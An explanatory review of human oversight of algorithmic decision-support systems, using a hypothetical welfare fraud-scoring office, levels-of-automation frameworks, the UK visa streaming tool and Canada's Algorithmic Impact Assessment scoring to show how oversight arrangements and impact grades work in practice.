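# Levels of Human Oversight for Algorithmic Decision Support

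## Scores, recommendations and the people who act on them

A decision support system is software that gives a person or organisation a score, ranking or recommendation to use in making a decision about someone. Banks use these systems to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and welfare agencies use them to find claims that may be fraudulent. Many use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases, while others apply rules written by hand. Recommender systems are closely related and select and order items, such as job candidates or social network posts, for someone to look at.

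These systems make mistakes that can deprive people of their income or liberty. Lawmakers have often responded by requiring a human somewhere in the process. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person, as Barot (2024) notes in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data-protection authority. How much this human can do depends on when the case reaches them and what other people and the software have already decided.

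### From an application form to a stopped payment

A hypothetical city welfare office receives 1,000 applications for rent support in a month and uses software to score them for fraud risk. The company that developed the software is its provider, and the office, which uses it under its own authority, is its deployer.

The provider starts with several years of past applications, including income, household size, address and the result of any investigation. Whoever selects the data could leave some out, such as an address field that mostly tracks which ethnic group lives where. The provider then needs a prediction target, which is what the system will estimate. The office wants to find fraud, but its archive only shows which cases investigators recorded as fraud. These records omit undiscovered fraud and may include misread forms counted as fraud. Staff who remember how those investigations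 went could object to the target before any software exists.

The provider next fits a model, a formula that turns the facts of an application into an estimate, and tests it on past cases. The office can ask to see the tests, or decline to buy. Once the system is running, each new application receives a score, here a number from 0 to 100. A caseworker could step in before the score is produced, because the model can use only what is in the file. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, gives the similar example of a welfare eligibility system that should alert a person, and hand the case over if necessary, when income records conflict or an applicant's hardship is undocumented.

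A score has no effect until the office attaches a consequence to it. The manager therefore sets a threshold of 70, the score at which the office starts treating cases differently. Below 70, the office pays without further checks. At 70 or above, the system recommends an investigation, and a reviewer, the person assigned to check outputs in individual cases, opens the file. The reviewer can telephone the applicant or ask for a payslip, and then either confirms the recommendation, which suspends the payment, or overrides it, which means deciding to depart from the system's output.

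If the office stops an applicant's payments, she may fall behind on rent within weeks. She can appeal, and an appeals officer can restore the money, but by then her landlord may have given her notice to leave. Appeals also help only the applicants who file them.

The EDPS points out that by the time a person reviews a recommendation, the software has already carried out a series of analytical steps. If the person accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process remains automated in effect, which the EDPS describes with the borrowed term "quasi-automation". In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on such a case, involving a credit score from the German company SCHUFA. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but according to Barot, bank staff relied on the score so systematically that the Court treated the score itself as the automated decision.

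### Fifty wrong outputs

Suppose the system flags 100 of the 1,000 applications for investigation, and that 50 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong in the following way.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The system produces 40 false positives, which are honest applications that it flags, and 10 false negatives, which are fraudulent applications that it fails to flag. The provider could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95 per cent, but this sounds better than it is, because fraud is rare enough here that flagging nobody would be right for 930 of the 1,000 applications. For an applicant whose flagged file is under review, the relevant figure is that 40 of every 100 flagged applications are honest.

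A perfect reviewer would override those 40 flags and confirm the other 60, but a real one will get some wrong. If she releases 30 honest applications and 10 fraudulent ones, the office ends with 30 errors (10 honest applicants still under suspicion and 20 frauds paid) instead of 50. If she releases 15 honest applications and 20 fraudulent ones, it ends with 55, more than if she had not intervened. This example is invented, but the research that Barot reviews includes cases in which human intervention lowered the quality of the results. Counting errors this way treats a wrongly paid claim and a wrongly stopped one as equally bad, which few people would accept.

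The reviewer never sees the 10 false negatives because she opens only flagged files. To find any of them, the office would also have to check some of the 900 unflagged applications. A random sample of 90 would include one false negative on average.

The manager has more influence over these numbers than the reviewer does. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 doubles the number of flagged cases to 200, of which 67 are fraudulent. With the same model, the office now catches seven more frauds and investigates 93 more honest households. Whether that trade is worth making is a policy question, and whoever enters the threshold on a settings page decides it, perhaps without much thought.

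### When the errors fall on one district

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications come from one district, Northside, where fraud is as common as elsewhere, at 7 per cent. The threshold remains 70 and the totals remain as in the table. The system flags 44 applications from Northside, of which 14 are fraudulent and 30 honest. It flags 56 from the rest of the city, of which 46 are fraudulent and 10 honest. An honest applicant's risk of being flagged is therefore about one in six in Northside, compared with about one in 74 elsewhere in the city.

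Thirty wrong flags in the same few streets do a different kind of damage from thirty scattered across a city, because they also harm people the system never scored. Neighbours hear of the investigations, and some may stop applying for support they are entitled to. Landlords may turn away tenants who depend on that support.

The true fraud rates are equal, but the office's investigators find fraud in 7 per cent of Northside's applications and in just under 6 per cent of the others, because all ten of the missed frauds are outside Northside. The provider could compound the problem by retraining the model on those findings, since the new version may then rate Northside as riskier.

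A reviewer who opens one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, because each of the 30 wrong flags may look reasonable by itself. Somebody has to count flags by district and have the power to change or withdraw the model. This is a task for institutional oversight, in which an organisation, regulator or public body controls the whole system rather than reviewing single cases.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the best-known real case of this kind, the tax authorities used an AI system to identify possible benefit fraud, and officials took part in the checking. According to *AI under supervision* (2024), an article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, the combination led to discriminatory outcomes, and the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant sums. The scandal is good evidence that large-scale errors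 can occur even with human checks. It does not by itself show how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the officials.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before welfare offices bought fraud scores. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, contains the ten-level scale that most later discussion starts from. The levels translate to the welfare office roughly as follows.

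| Level | Division of work | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | A caseworker reads each file unaided |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | Software lists every step the rules allow |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | Software removes the steps that do not fit the case |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | Software recommends an investigation |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The payment stops once a caseworker confirms |
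| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The payment stops on Friday unless a caseworker objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The payment stops and a caseworker receives a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The payment stops; a caseworker finds out by looking up the file |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person | The payment stops; software selects which cases to report |
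| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | The payment stops and no caseworker can intervene |

The welfare office operates at more than one level. Its flagged applications are at level 5, because a payment stops only after a reviewer confirms. The 900 unflagged applications are at level 7 or higher, because they go through without anyone's approval. The step from level 5 to level 6, from approval to veto, matters more than its place in the list suggests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) treats it as a change in kind.

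In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scheme by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An office might automate the collection and scoring of tax records almost entirely, while one caseworker decides what to do and another stops the payment. Saying that a human decides would be true of that office, but it would leave out the automated collection and scoring, which make up half of the process.

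Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also criticizes the scale, objecting that a single line from human control to automation forces designers to give up one to get the other. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that good design can often provide plenty of both. A camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. In the welfare office, software might gather every document and point out which two income records disagree, so that the caseworker can judge better than she could with paper files. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

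### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used examples from process plants and flight decks to examine what happens to operators when part of their work is automated. She wrote that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to monitor the system and do the tasks they could not automate. The operator's skills fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

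Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not reliably solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious objection was that the human monitor has "an impossible task", because a person has no clear grounds for rejecting the decisions of a computer that a company installed to replace inadequate human judgement.

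Not all of this applies to a welfare office. When forty flags in a hundred are wrong, reviewers encounter errors often, unlike someone watching a display on which nothing happens. A reviewer who phones an applicant can also learn something the model didn't have. But a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it is in the same position as Bainbridge's monitor, with no independent grounds for an override.

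Such checking can fail through what psychologists later called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, Skitka calls following a wrong output a commission error and missing an unflagged problem an omission error. In the welfare office, suspending an honest applicant's payment based on the score alone would be a commission error. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle.

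### The question for oversight

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI that name three arrangements under the requirement *Human Agency and Oversight*: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Roughly, these mean that a person contributes to every decision, supervises a system that runs by default, or has authority over whether and how anyone uses the system. The group conceded that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human in command also covers the decision whether to use a system, which the ten levels leave out because they assume somebody has already decided to install the computer.

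The phrase "in the loop" already had several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training material. A law that requires a human in the loop could therefore create quite different jobs for that person.

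For the welfare office, human oversight could mean a reviewer with ten minutes per file, a manager who reconsiders the score threshold every month, or a city council that refuses to buy the system. The office has to know how much human involvement it needs, what kind, and how early. The same question applies to a music app that suggests songs, though a much easier answer will presumably do. Regulators often sort such cases by impact level, a grade for the harm a system's decisions could do, on the view that higher impact calls for closer human control.

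## Human in the loop, on the loop and in command

Moving up one level on the ten-level scale can change what happens when the human does nothing, even though the scale suggests that control is a matter of degree, with each level giving the computer a little more authority than the one before. At level 5, a welfare payment stops only if the caseworker approves, while at level 6 it stops on Friday unless she objects. If she is ill all week, the applicant keeps the payment at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

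### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux base their definitions on what a decision process would produce without the person. A human is in the loop if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, modify or override a decision or change the process itself. The older scale obscures this difference because it ranks arrangements by how much authority the computer has, so moving from requiring a person's approval to allowing a veto looks no bigger than moving from a few suggestions to one.

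Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight can lead to the same outcome in a single case. A caseworker can stop a suspension by refusing to approve it in the first arrangement or by vetoing it in the second. The arrangements differ when nobody acts on a case, because an in-the-loop system holds the decision until someone approves it, while an on-the-loop system lets it take effect.

Waiting for human approval does not always protect people. If a caseworker must approve the suspension of a payment, the payment continues during a backlog. If she must approve the start of a payment, the same backlog leaves new applicants without rent support. An office that uses an approval step to protect people therefore has to check what happens to them while approval is pending.

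A caseworker with a veto may also read a file carefully and let the suspension go ahead. The outcome is the same as it would have been without her. Baum and Laux still count her attention as valuable because she would have stopped a faulty suspension, but that is true only if she would have recognised the fault.

### When the correction comes

A person on the loop can exercise control at three different times. In synchronous control, the person watches the system at work and can intervene before a decision takes effect, like the caseworker who has a veto until Friday. Only synchronous control can change a decision already under way.

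In asynchronous control, a person reviews decisions afterwards and corrects the system's future behaviour. A manager who reads a sample of last month's suspensions might adjust the settings or have the provider retrain the model. Next month's applicants may benefit, but an applicant who has already lost her payment needs a separate decision, such as a successful appeal, to get it back.

In anticipatory control, a person sets limits in advance. The manager might bar the software from recommending an investigation when income records are missing. This protects applicants she will never hear of, but not those whose circumstances she did not foresee. Sometimes control is feasible only in advance. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are.

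Every design choice limits what a system does later, so they count a limit as anticipatory control, rather than ordinary design, only if it applies to a live system in a particular setting and someone can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. The office's threshold of 70 qualifies if the manager can revise it, but it is ordinary design if the provider fixed it before delivery and nobody can change it.

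Asynchronous control also depends on somebody acting on the review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they checked logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors' feedback led to only one model update, and they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. This was a small study of one course, but the same difficulty is likely to arise wherever reviewers never learn what happened to their comments.

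Human in command, the third arrangement in the European expert group's guidelines, partly overlaps with these. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* as humans determining the high-level functioning of a system. A manager who sets limits on the fraud software, or switches it off, is both in command and on the loop. A city council that refuses to buy the software is in command but not on the loop, because there is no running process to correct. Baum and Laux's taxonomy covers only systems in operation, so it excludes the decision whether to have one.

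### Dividing the work of oversight

The timings don't specify who makes the corrections or what they need to know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so appointing someone to do it is not enough.

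They separate the task, including the people who carry it out with the software, from its oversight, which they divide into at least three layers.

| Layer | What the overseer does | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm | A reviewer telephones an applicant and prevents a wrongful suspension |
| Systemic | Looks for patterns across cases and changes the system or the way people work with it | An analyst counts flags by district, notices Northside and has the model retrained |
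| Compliance | Enforces legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer finds that the Northside flags breach equality law and orders the office to stop using the model |

More time per file would not help the reviewer find the Northside pattern, as the analyst can, because it does not appear in any single file. But the analyst is likely to notice a wrongful suspension only after the rent is overdue.

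Gaube and colleagues examined a similar case in hiring, where software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio can cause transcription errors that lower the score, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager who sees a warning about errors in a recording can disregard its score. A technician compares scores between groups, and compliance officers judge whether the differences are unfair. Writing down these roles showed that responsibility could be lost between two designated overseers. Adding layers of oversight can increase this risk, because each person may assume that someone else is watching.

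### Sign-offs, batches and flagged files

Suppose a manager at the welfare office must sign every suspension, and she signs them all without reading them. Baum and Laux class her as in the loop because no payment stops until she signs. A person can therefore meet their definition while adding only delay. The legal tests for real involvement require more, including the authority and competence to change the result.

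Batch review is harder to classify. If the week's suspensions take effect on Friday unless the manager strikes names from a list, she has synchronous control with a delay. Her control is synchronous as long as she can act before the decisions take effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux also put decisions "released only after batch review" under this heading, which is hard to reconcile with their treatment of signatures. If nothing leaves the office until she has finished, her review is a gate. If the list reaches her the following Monday, after the suspensions have taken effect, her control is asynchronous.

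If the process is the office's handling of all 1,000 applications, the reviewer who opens only flagged files fits neither definition. She isn't in the loop, because 900 payments go out without her. She isn't on the loop either, because the flagged cases wait for her instead of reaching a decision by default. Describing the work as two processes solves this. The 100 flagged applications can't proceed without her, and she has no part in the other 900. Baum and Laux accept that their labels depend on where one draws the boundary of a process. An office could exploit this by describing only the part of its work that involves a person.

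### The UK visa streaming tool

The boundary mattered in a dispute over software that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used from 2015 to 2020. The "streaming tool" sorted visa applications into green, amber and red by supposed risk, based partly on nationality. An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. Amber and red applications received extra checks, such as verifying documents or telephoning an employer.

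The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) inspected two visa centres in 2016 and 2017. Its report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives these figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017, and the number of decisions the centre expected from each officer.

| Rating | Applications | Expected decisions per officer per day | Refused |
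|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 51.4% |

In a working day of about seven and a half hours, this allows six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one. Managers also had to review decisions that departed from the rating (a refused green or a granted red), but not those that agreed with it. Over 3,600 decisions departed from the rating in those two months, and the centre had five managers to check them. ICIBI warned that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool", because officers might look for evidence that supported the rating and overlook evidence against it.

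The refusal rates alone do not prove that this happened. A tool that predicted risk well would produce the same pattern even if officers ignored it. Officers also granted almost half of the red applications, and in a later report, quoted by the immigration information service EIN, inspectors were confident that red applications were not automatically refused. The working arrangements are stronger evidence. Officers had less time for green cases, and managers were less likely to notice a mistaken decision if it matched the colour rating. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

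The Home Office rejected the criticism, saying that an officer assessed every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour, and that since April 2017 a daily random check had included green applications that officers had granted. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory. The Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). It withdrew the tool that August before a hearing, so no court ruled on the argument.

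By Baum and Laux's definitions, the Home Office was right about the visa decision. An officer was in the loop, because no visa was granted or refused without one. But the rating came from an earlier process, which ran as soon as an assistant had entered the application. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, warn that an automated step early in a process can rule out later outcomes despite human input, and that focusing on the final step can distract from the early one. For a Croydon applicant, the early step determined how long an officer was expected to spend on her case and who would check the result.

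The Home Office continued to sort applications after it withdrew the tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes a replacement that sends each application to junior or senior staff according to its complexity. In October 2021 the Home Office also brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a ministerial authorisation. Neal's inspectors found that overall, officers were deciding applications on their merits, though complex ones were taking longer.

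### One person in two roles

The welfare office might ask its reviewer to decide flagged cases and also to notice when the software is going wrong. Baum and Laux allow one person to do both but insist that the roles remain distinct. As an overseer, she has to judge a process that includes her own decisions. A reviewer with a daily quota has a reason not to find problems that would slow her down.

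A caseworker's judgement may also have come to depend on the system. Baum and Laux call human and machine "complementary" when the person could have formed the same judgement by other means, and "hybrid" when she could not. After years of reading scored files, a caseworker may assess risk in much the same way as the model, even when she disagrees with a particular score, which would make her a poor independent check on it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, or designing the software to show the caseworker where her decisions differ from an outside benchmark.

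### Does oversight have to come from outside?

Baum and Laux argue that the human oversight required by law is always a form of on-the-loop control. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a person in this role stands outside the process and is not a necessary link in it.

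They use this to compare two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts "solely" automated decisions, which most naturally calls for a gate, where a person must approve each decision. The manager who signs approvals mechanically might satisfy its literal wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. A well-prepared person with a veto could therefore protect applicants better than a person whose approval is mandatory but mechanical.

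Many laws, however, require a person to take part in the decision. In a review for the legal journal Jotwell, Hildebrandt notes that many other jurisdictions have default bans similar to Article 22. Palmiotto points out that Article 14 itself forbids decisions based on biometric identification, such as a face match, unless at least two people have verified the result. Under the EU's rules for ETIAS, a travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need visas, software issues an authorisation if its searches find nothing, and officials decide the remaining cases, so nobody is refused without a human decision.

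Article 22 is mixed too. Where one of its exceptions permits a fully automated decision, the affected person can demand human intervention and contest the result, which is a switch. Baum and Laux can reply that one person may hold both roles, and they do not claim that their taxonomy interprets the AI Act. But a trained reviewer whose approval is mandatory also seems to fit their wording for an overseer, unless one assumes that oversight comes from outside. Their claim is more useful as advice on what to ask of an overseer than as a description of what the laws require.

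In common usage, "in the loop" is the stricter grade of oversight and "on the loop" the looser one. Chiodo and colleagues express this view mathematically by modeling the system as a program that can ask a person questions. The human is more in the loop the more questions the program asks, but a question counts only if the answer can change which result the program produces. The power to stop the program altogether does not count. A driver who can only accept or reject one suggested route is on the loop, in what they call trivial monitoring. A driver who picks from several routes at the end has more influence, and one who shapes the route throughout has the most.

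The two accounts disagree about the first driver. Baum and Laux would call her a gate if the car cannot set off without her acceptance. Both accounts agree about the welfare reviewer, who changes the result by choosing between suspension and payment. Chiodo and colleagues measure how much a person can shape a decision, which is closer to what people usually mean by human control. Baum and Laux identify what happens when that person does nothing. An office benefits from replacing a veto with mandatory approval because an overloaded reviewer then delays suspensions instead of letting them through. The change does not make her more attentive, and she may have less time for each file because she must sign every one.

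## How the impact of a decision system is measured

A welfare office choosing between a human veto and mandatory human approval needs to know how much harm a wrong decision can do. That harm is hard to express as one number, because a system may hurt a few people badly or thousands slightly, and the effects may last a week or be permanent.

### The components of impact

Severity is how much one wrong decision hurts the person it concerns, and probability is how often wrong decisions happen. In a welfare office where the software wrongly flags 40 of 930 honest applicants, the probability is about 4 per cent. Multiplying severity and probability by the number of people affected gives a rough total for the expected harm. A music app that makes ten million suggestions a day and gets three in ten wrong still does little damage, because each mistake hardly matters.

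How long a problem lasts is easy to confuse with whether its harm can be reversed. A visa that arrives a week late is a brief problem, but an applicant who missed her father's funeral because of it cannot attend it later. A tax office that underpays someone for ten years causes lasting harm, but it can reverse much of that harm by paying the arrears with interest. The welfare office's mistakes start out reversible, since it can always repay the money, but become less so once someone loses a tenancy that repayment cannot restore.

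The severity of a decision's impact depends partly on how vulnerable the applicant is. Losing a month's payment is an inconvenience for an applicant with savings but may mean eviction for one without. An office rarely knows which applicants have savings, but it knows that people who apply for rent support tend to have little money, and it can grade the system's impact accordingly.

The last component is the effect on groups, such as the concentration of wrong flags in Northside, which no single case shows.

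Combining these components into a single grade requires a value judgement. For example, if an assessor multiplies severity by the number of people affected, someone has to decide how many late payments count as much as one eviction.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a points system to measure the impact of its decision systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such software, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is responsible for the directive, updated the scoring in 2025 and explains it in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the October 2025 version, 65 questions about risk can add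 up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The department divides its points by 169. A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The level determines what the directive requires of the department, including how closely people must be involved.

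The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the new questions, which cover most of the components of impact.

| Component | What the questionnaire asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How large the impact could be on individuals' rights, on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, on their health and on their economic interests, each on a four-point scale |
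| Probability | How bad it could be for someone if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, but not how often this happens |
| Reversibility | Whether impacts are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible |
| Duration | Whether impacts are brief, last for months, last for years or are perpetual |
| Number of people | What proportion of the department's clients the system will apply to |
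| Vulnerability | Whether the service reaches "equity denied groups" |
| Effects on groups | Whether some groups will experience the worst impacts, and whether the team tests performance across groups |

The biggest omission is the probability of error. Other parts of the directive require a department to test its system for accuracy, but none of the questions covers error rates, so a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases could receive the same score as one that is wrong once in ten. The answer to the question about numbers is a proportion, so it is 100 per cent both for a system that scores every applicant to a programme with 1,000 clients and for one that scores every taxpayer in the country.

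### A score of 88

Suppose a federal department builds fraud-detection software like the welfare office's, and its answers add up to 88 of a possible 169 points. That is 52 per cent, which puts the project at Level III.

The questionnaire has another 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 75 points. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, including whether an audit trail records every recommendation and whether clients can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points (80 per cent), the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. That deduction lowers the department's risk score from 88 points to 74.8, or 44 per cent of the maximum, and the project falls to Level II.

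With 59 mitigation points instead of 60, the system would get no deduction and stay at Level III. A human would then have to make the final decision on each application, which Level II does not require.

The deduction can move many projects to a lower level. A raw score between 51 and about 59 per cent drops from Level III to Level II. Scores between 76 and about 88 per cent, which make up half of the highest band, drop from Level IV to Level III.

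### Do mitigation measures lower the level?

The page that sets out the deduction also states that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The two passages can be reconciled because they apply at different stages. The deduction is part of the calculation that produces the level, while the statement concerns the measures that the directive requires once the department knows its level. A department with a Level III project therefore cannot lower it to Level II by carrying out the required peer review. To change the level, it has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

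Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires many of the measures that the questionnaire counts as mitigation. One is Gender-based Analysis Plus, a Canadian government method for checking how a policy affects different groups of people, which the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) requires from Level II upwards. Another is a way to challenge decisions, which the directive requires at every level. A department can therefore earn credit towards a lower level by taking measures that are already mandatory.

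A team can earn the credit before doing anything it has promised. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when the questions begin "Will you", and again before launch, when they begin "Have you". A team that promises enough in the first assessment can plan for a Level II system. If it breaks those promises, the second assessment should return the project to Level III, but by then the department may have designed the work around software that decides by itself.

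Not all mitigation measures reduce the harm to the person affected. An audit trail helps officials reconstruct a wrongful suspension, but it does not make the suspension less severe for the person who cannot pay her rent. A fast appeal does, because it shortens the harm. The tool adds up the points for both and applies one deduction. The resulting level is best understood as an estimate of the risk that remains under good management, so "impact level" is a misleading name. This matters because the level also determines whether a person must make the final decision. A department can therefore avoid that requirement by producing documents, without showing that they adequately replace the person.

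### Adding up unlike harms

Severe, permanent harm does not by itself put a project at a high level, because the tool adds points for such harm to points for unrelated matters, such as who collected the data or whether the system connects to other IT systems. The data area can contribute more points than the impact area. A project with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31 per cent, and be placed at Level II. A real project is unlikely to score this way, since a system that can do such serious harm almost always uses personal information, which adds points.

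A different rule would let the worst answer set a minimum level. For example, a project with irreversible effects on health could not fall below Level III, whatever its other answers. This would fit the idea that some harms call for close control however tidy the data is. It would also push more projects into the upper levels, including some whose irreversible outcome is extremely unlikely, because the tool does not measure probability.

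Anyone can repeat the addition, and a critic who disagrees with a published level can find the answer that produced it. A panel of experts that weighed everything together might reach better conclusions, but outsiders would find those conclusions harder to check.

Any scheme that attaches different duties to different levels needs a cut-off somewhere. On this scale, 85 points is 50.3 per cent and 87 points is 51.5 per cent, so two points can separate Level II from Level III. This small margin is a problem because the points are not precise measurements. Many depend on whether an official considers an impact "moderate" or "high", and a team that knows where the cut-off lies can reconsider a borderline answer.

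The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A team that investigates its system's effects and finds them serious will therefore score higher than a team that never investigates. In the example above, a department that left one three-point risk uninvestigated would score 85 instead of 88 and reach Level II without the deduction.

Some such rule is practical because much is unknown at the start of a project, and choosing the highest option every time would put most early designs at Level III or IV. Some questions, such as those about bias in the training data, also offer "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation. But a department could instead assume the worst until it finds out, which would give it a reason to do the research. The present rule rewards ignorance at least until the second assessment, and the instruction does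 not limit the rule to the first.

### Departments grading themselves

The department that wants to use a system also fills in the questionnaire. It knows the system best, but it has a reason to prefer a lower level, which brings fewer duties. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early report on the tool, said that critics thought the score left room for interpretation. The measures attached to each level were also vague. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive said that people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

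Outside experts provide a partial check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* expects reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, such as having worked on the system or receiving payment for the review. But the directive requires peer review only from Level II upwards, so a department that wrongly grades its project at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a proposal for legislators, instead lists some systems that always need an assessment and provides for an expert audit, an expert board and a supervisory authority.

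Publication, the other check, started slowly. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five assessments published since April 2019. As possible reasons, they suggested that the directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, that the pandemic had diverted staff, and that some institutions may not have known about the rules. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023).

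It is hard to tell from the federal government's first AI register, released in November 2025, how many systems should have a published assessment, or which ones. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86 per cent of the systems internally. Many of those probably make no decisions about anyone and need no assessment. A more useful finding is that the entries describe the technology but mostly leave out the judgement and training of the people who operate it.

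Comparing levels across years is also risky because the questionnaire keeps changing. An earlier version of the secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that officials have revised both the criteria and the scoring formula.

### A published assessment of visa triage

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single assessment. It examines the immigration department's software for visitor visa applications from abroad. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it never refuses anyone. An officer still screens every applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision. According to the assessment, the officer does not see the system's analysis.

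The department graded the system at Level II, or moderate, and rated its impact on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It justified this by saying that the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings. But sorting can affect an application long before an officer decides it, by changing how much time and scrutiny it receives, as happened with the British visa streaming tool. The department's reasoning is therefore reasonable only if wrongful refusal is the sole harm that matters.

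Das and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5 per cent of the posts dealt specifically with visitor visas, and many of these were about waiting. One applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. The researchers argue that the assessment misses this harm because it concentrates on the decision and hardly considers the months of waiting before it.

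The study shows that a department can answer the questions about "the decision" correctly and still leave out an effect that applicants consider serious. It does not show that the software caused the delays. The software may well have shortened the wait for many people, which was one reason for using it, and people who post on Reddit about their visas are not a representative sample of applicants.

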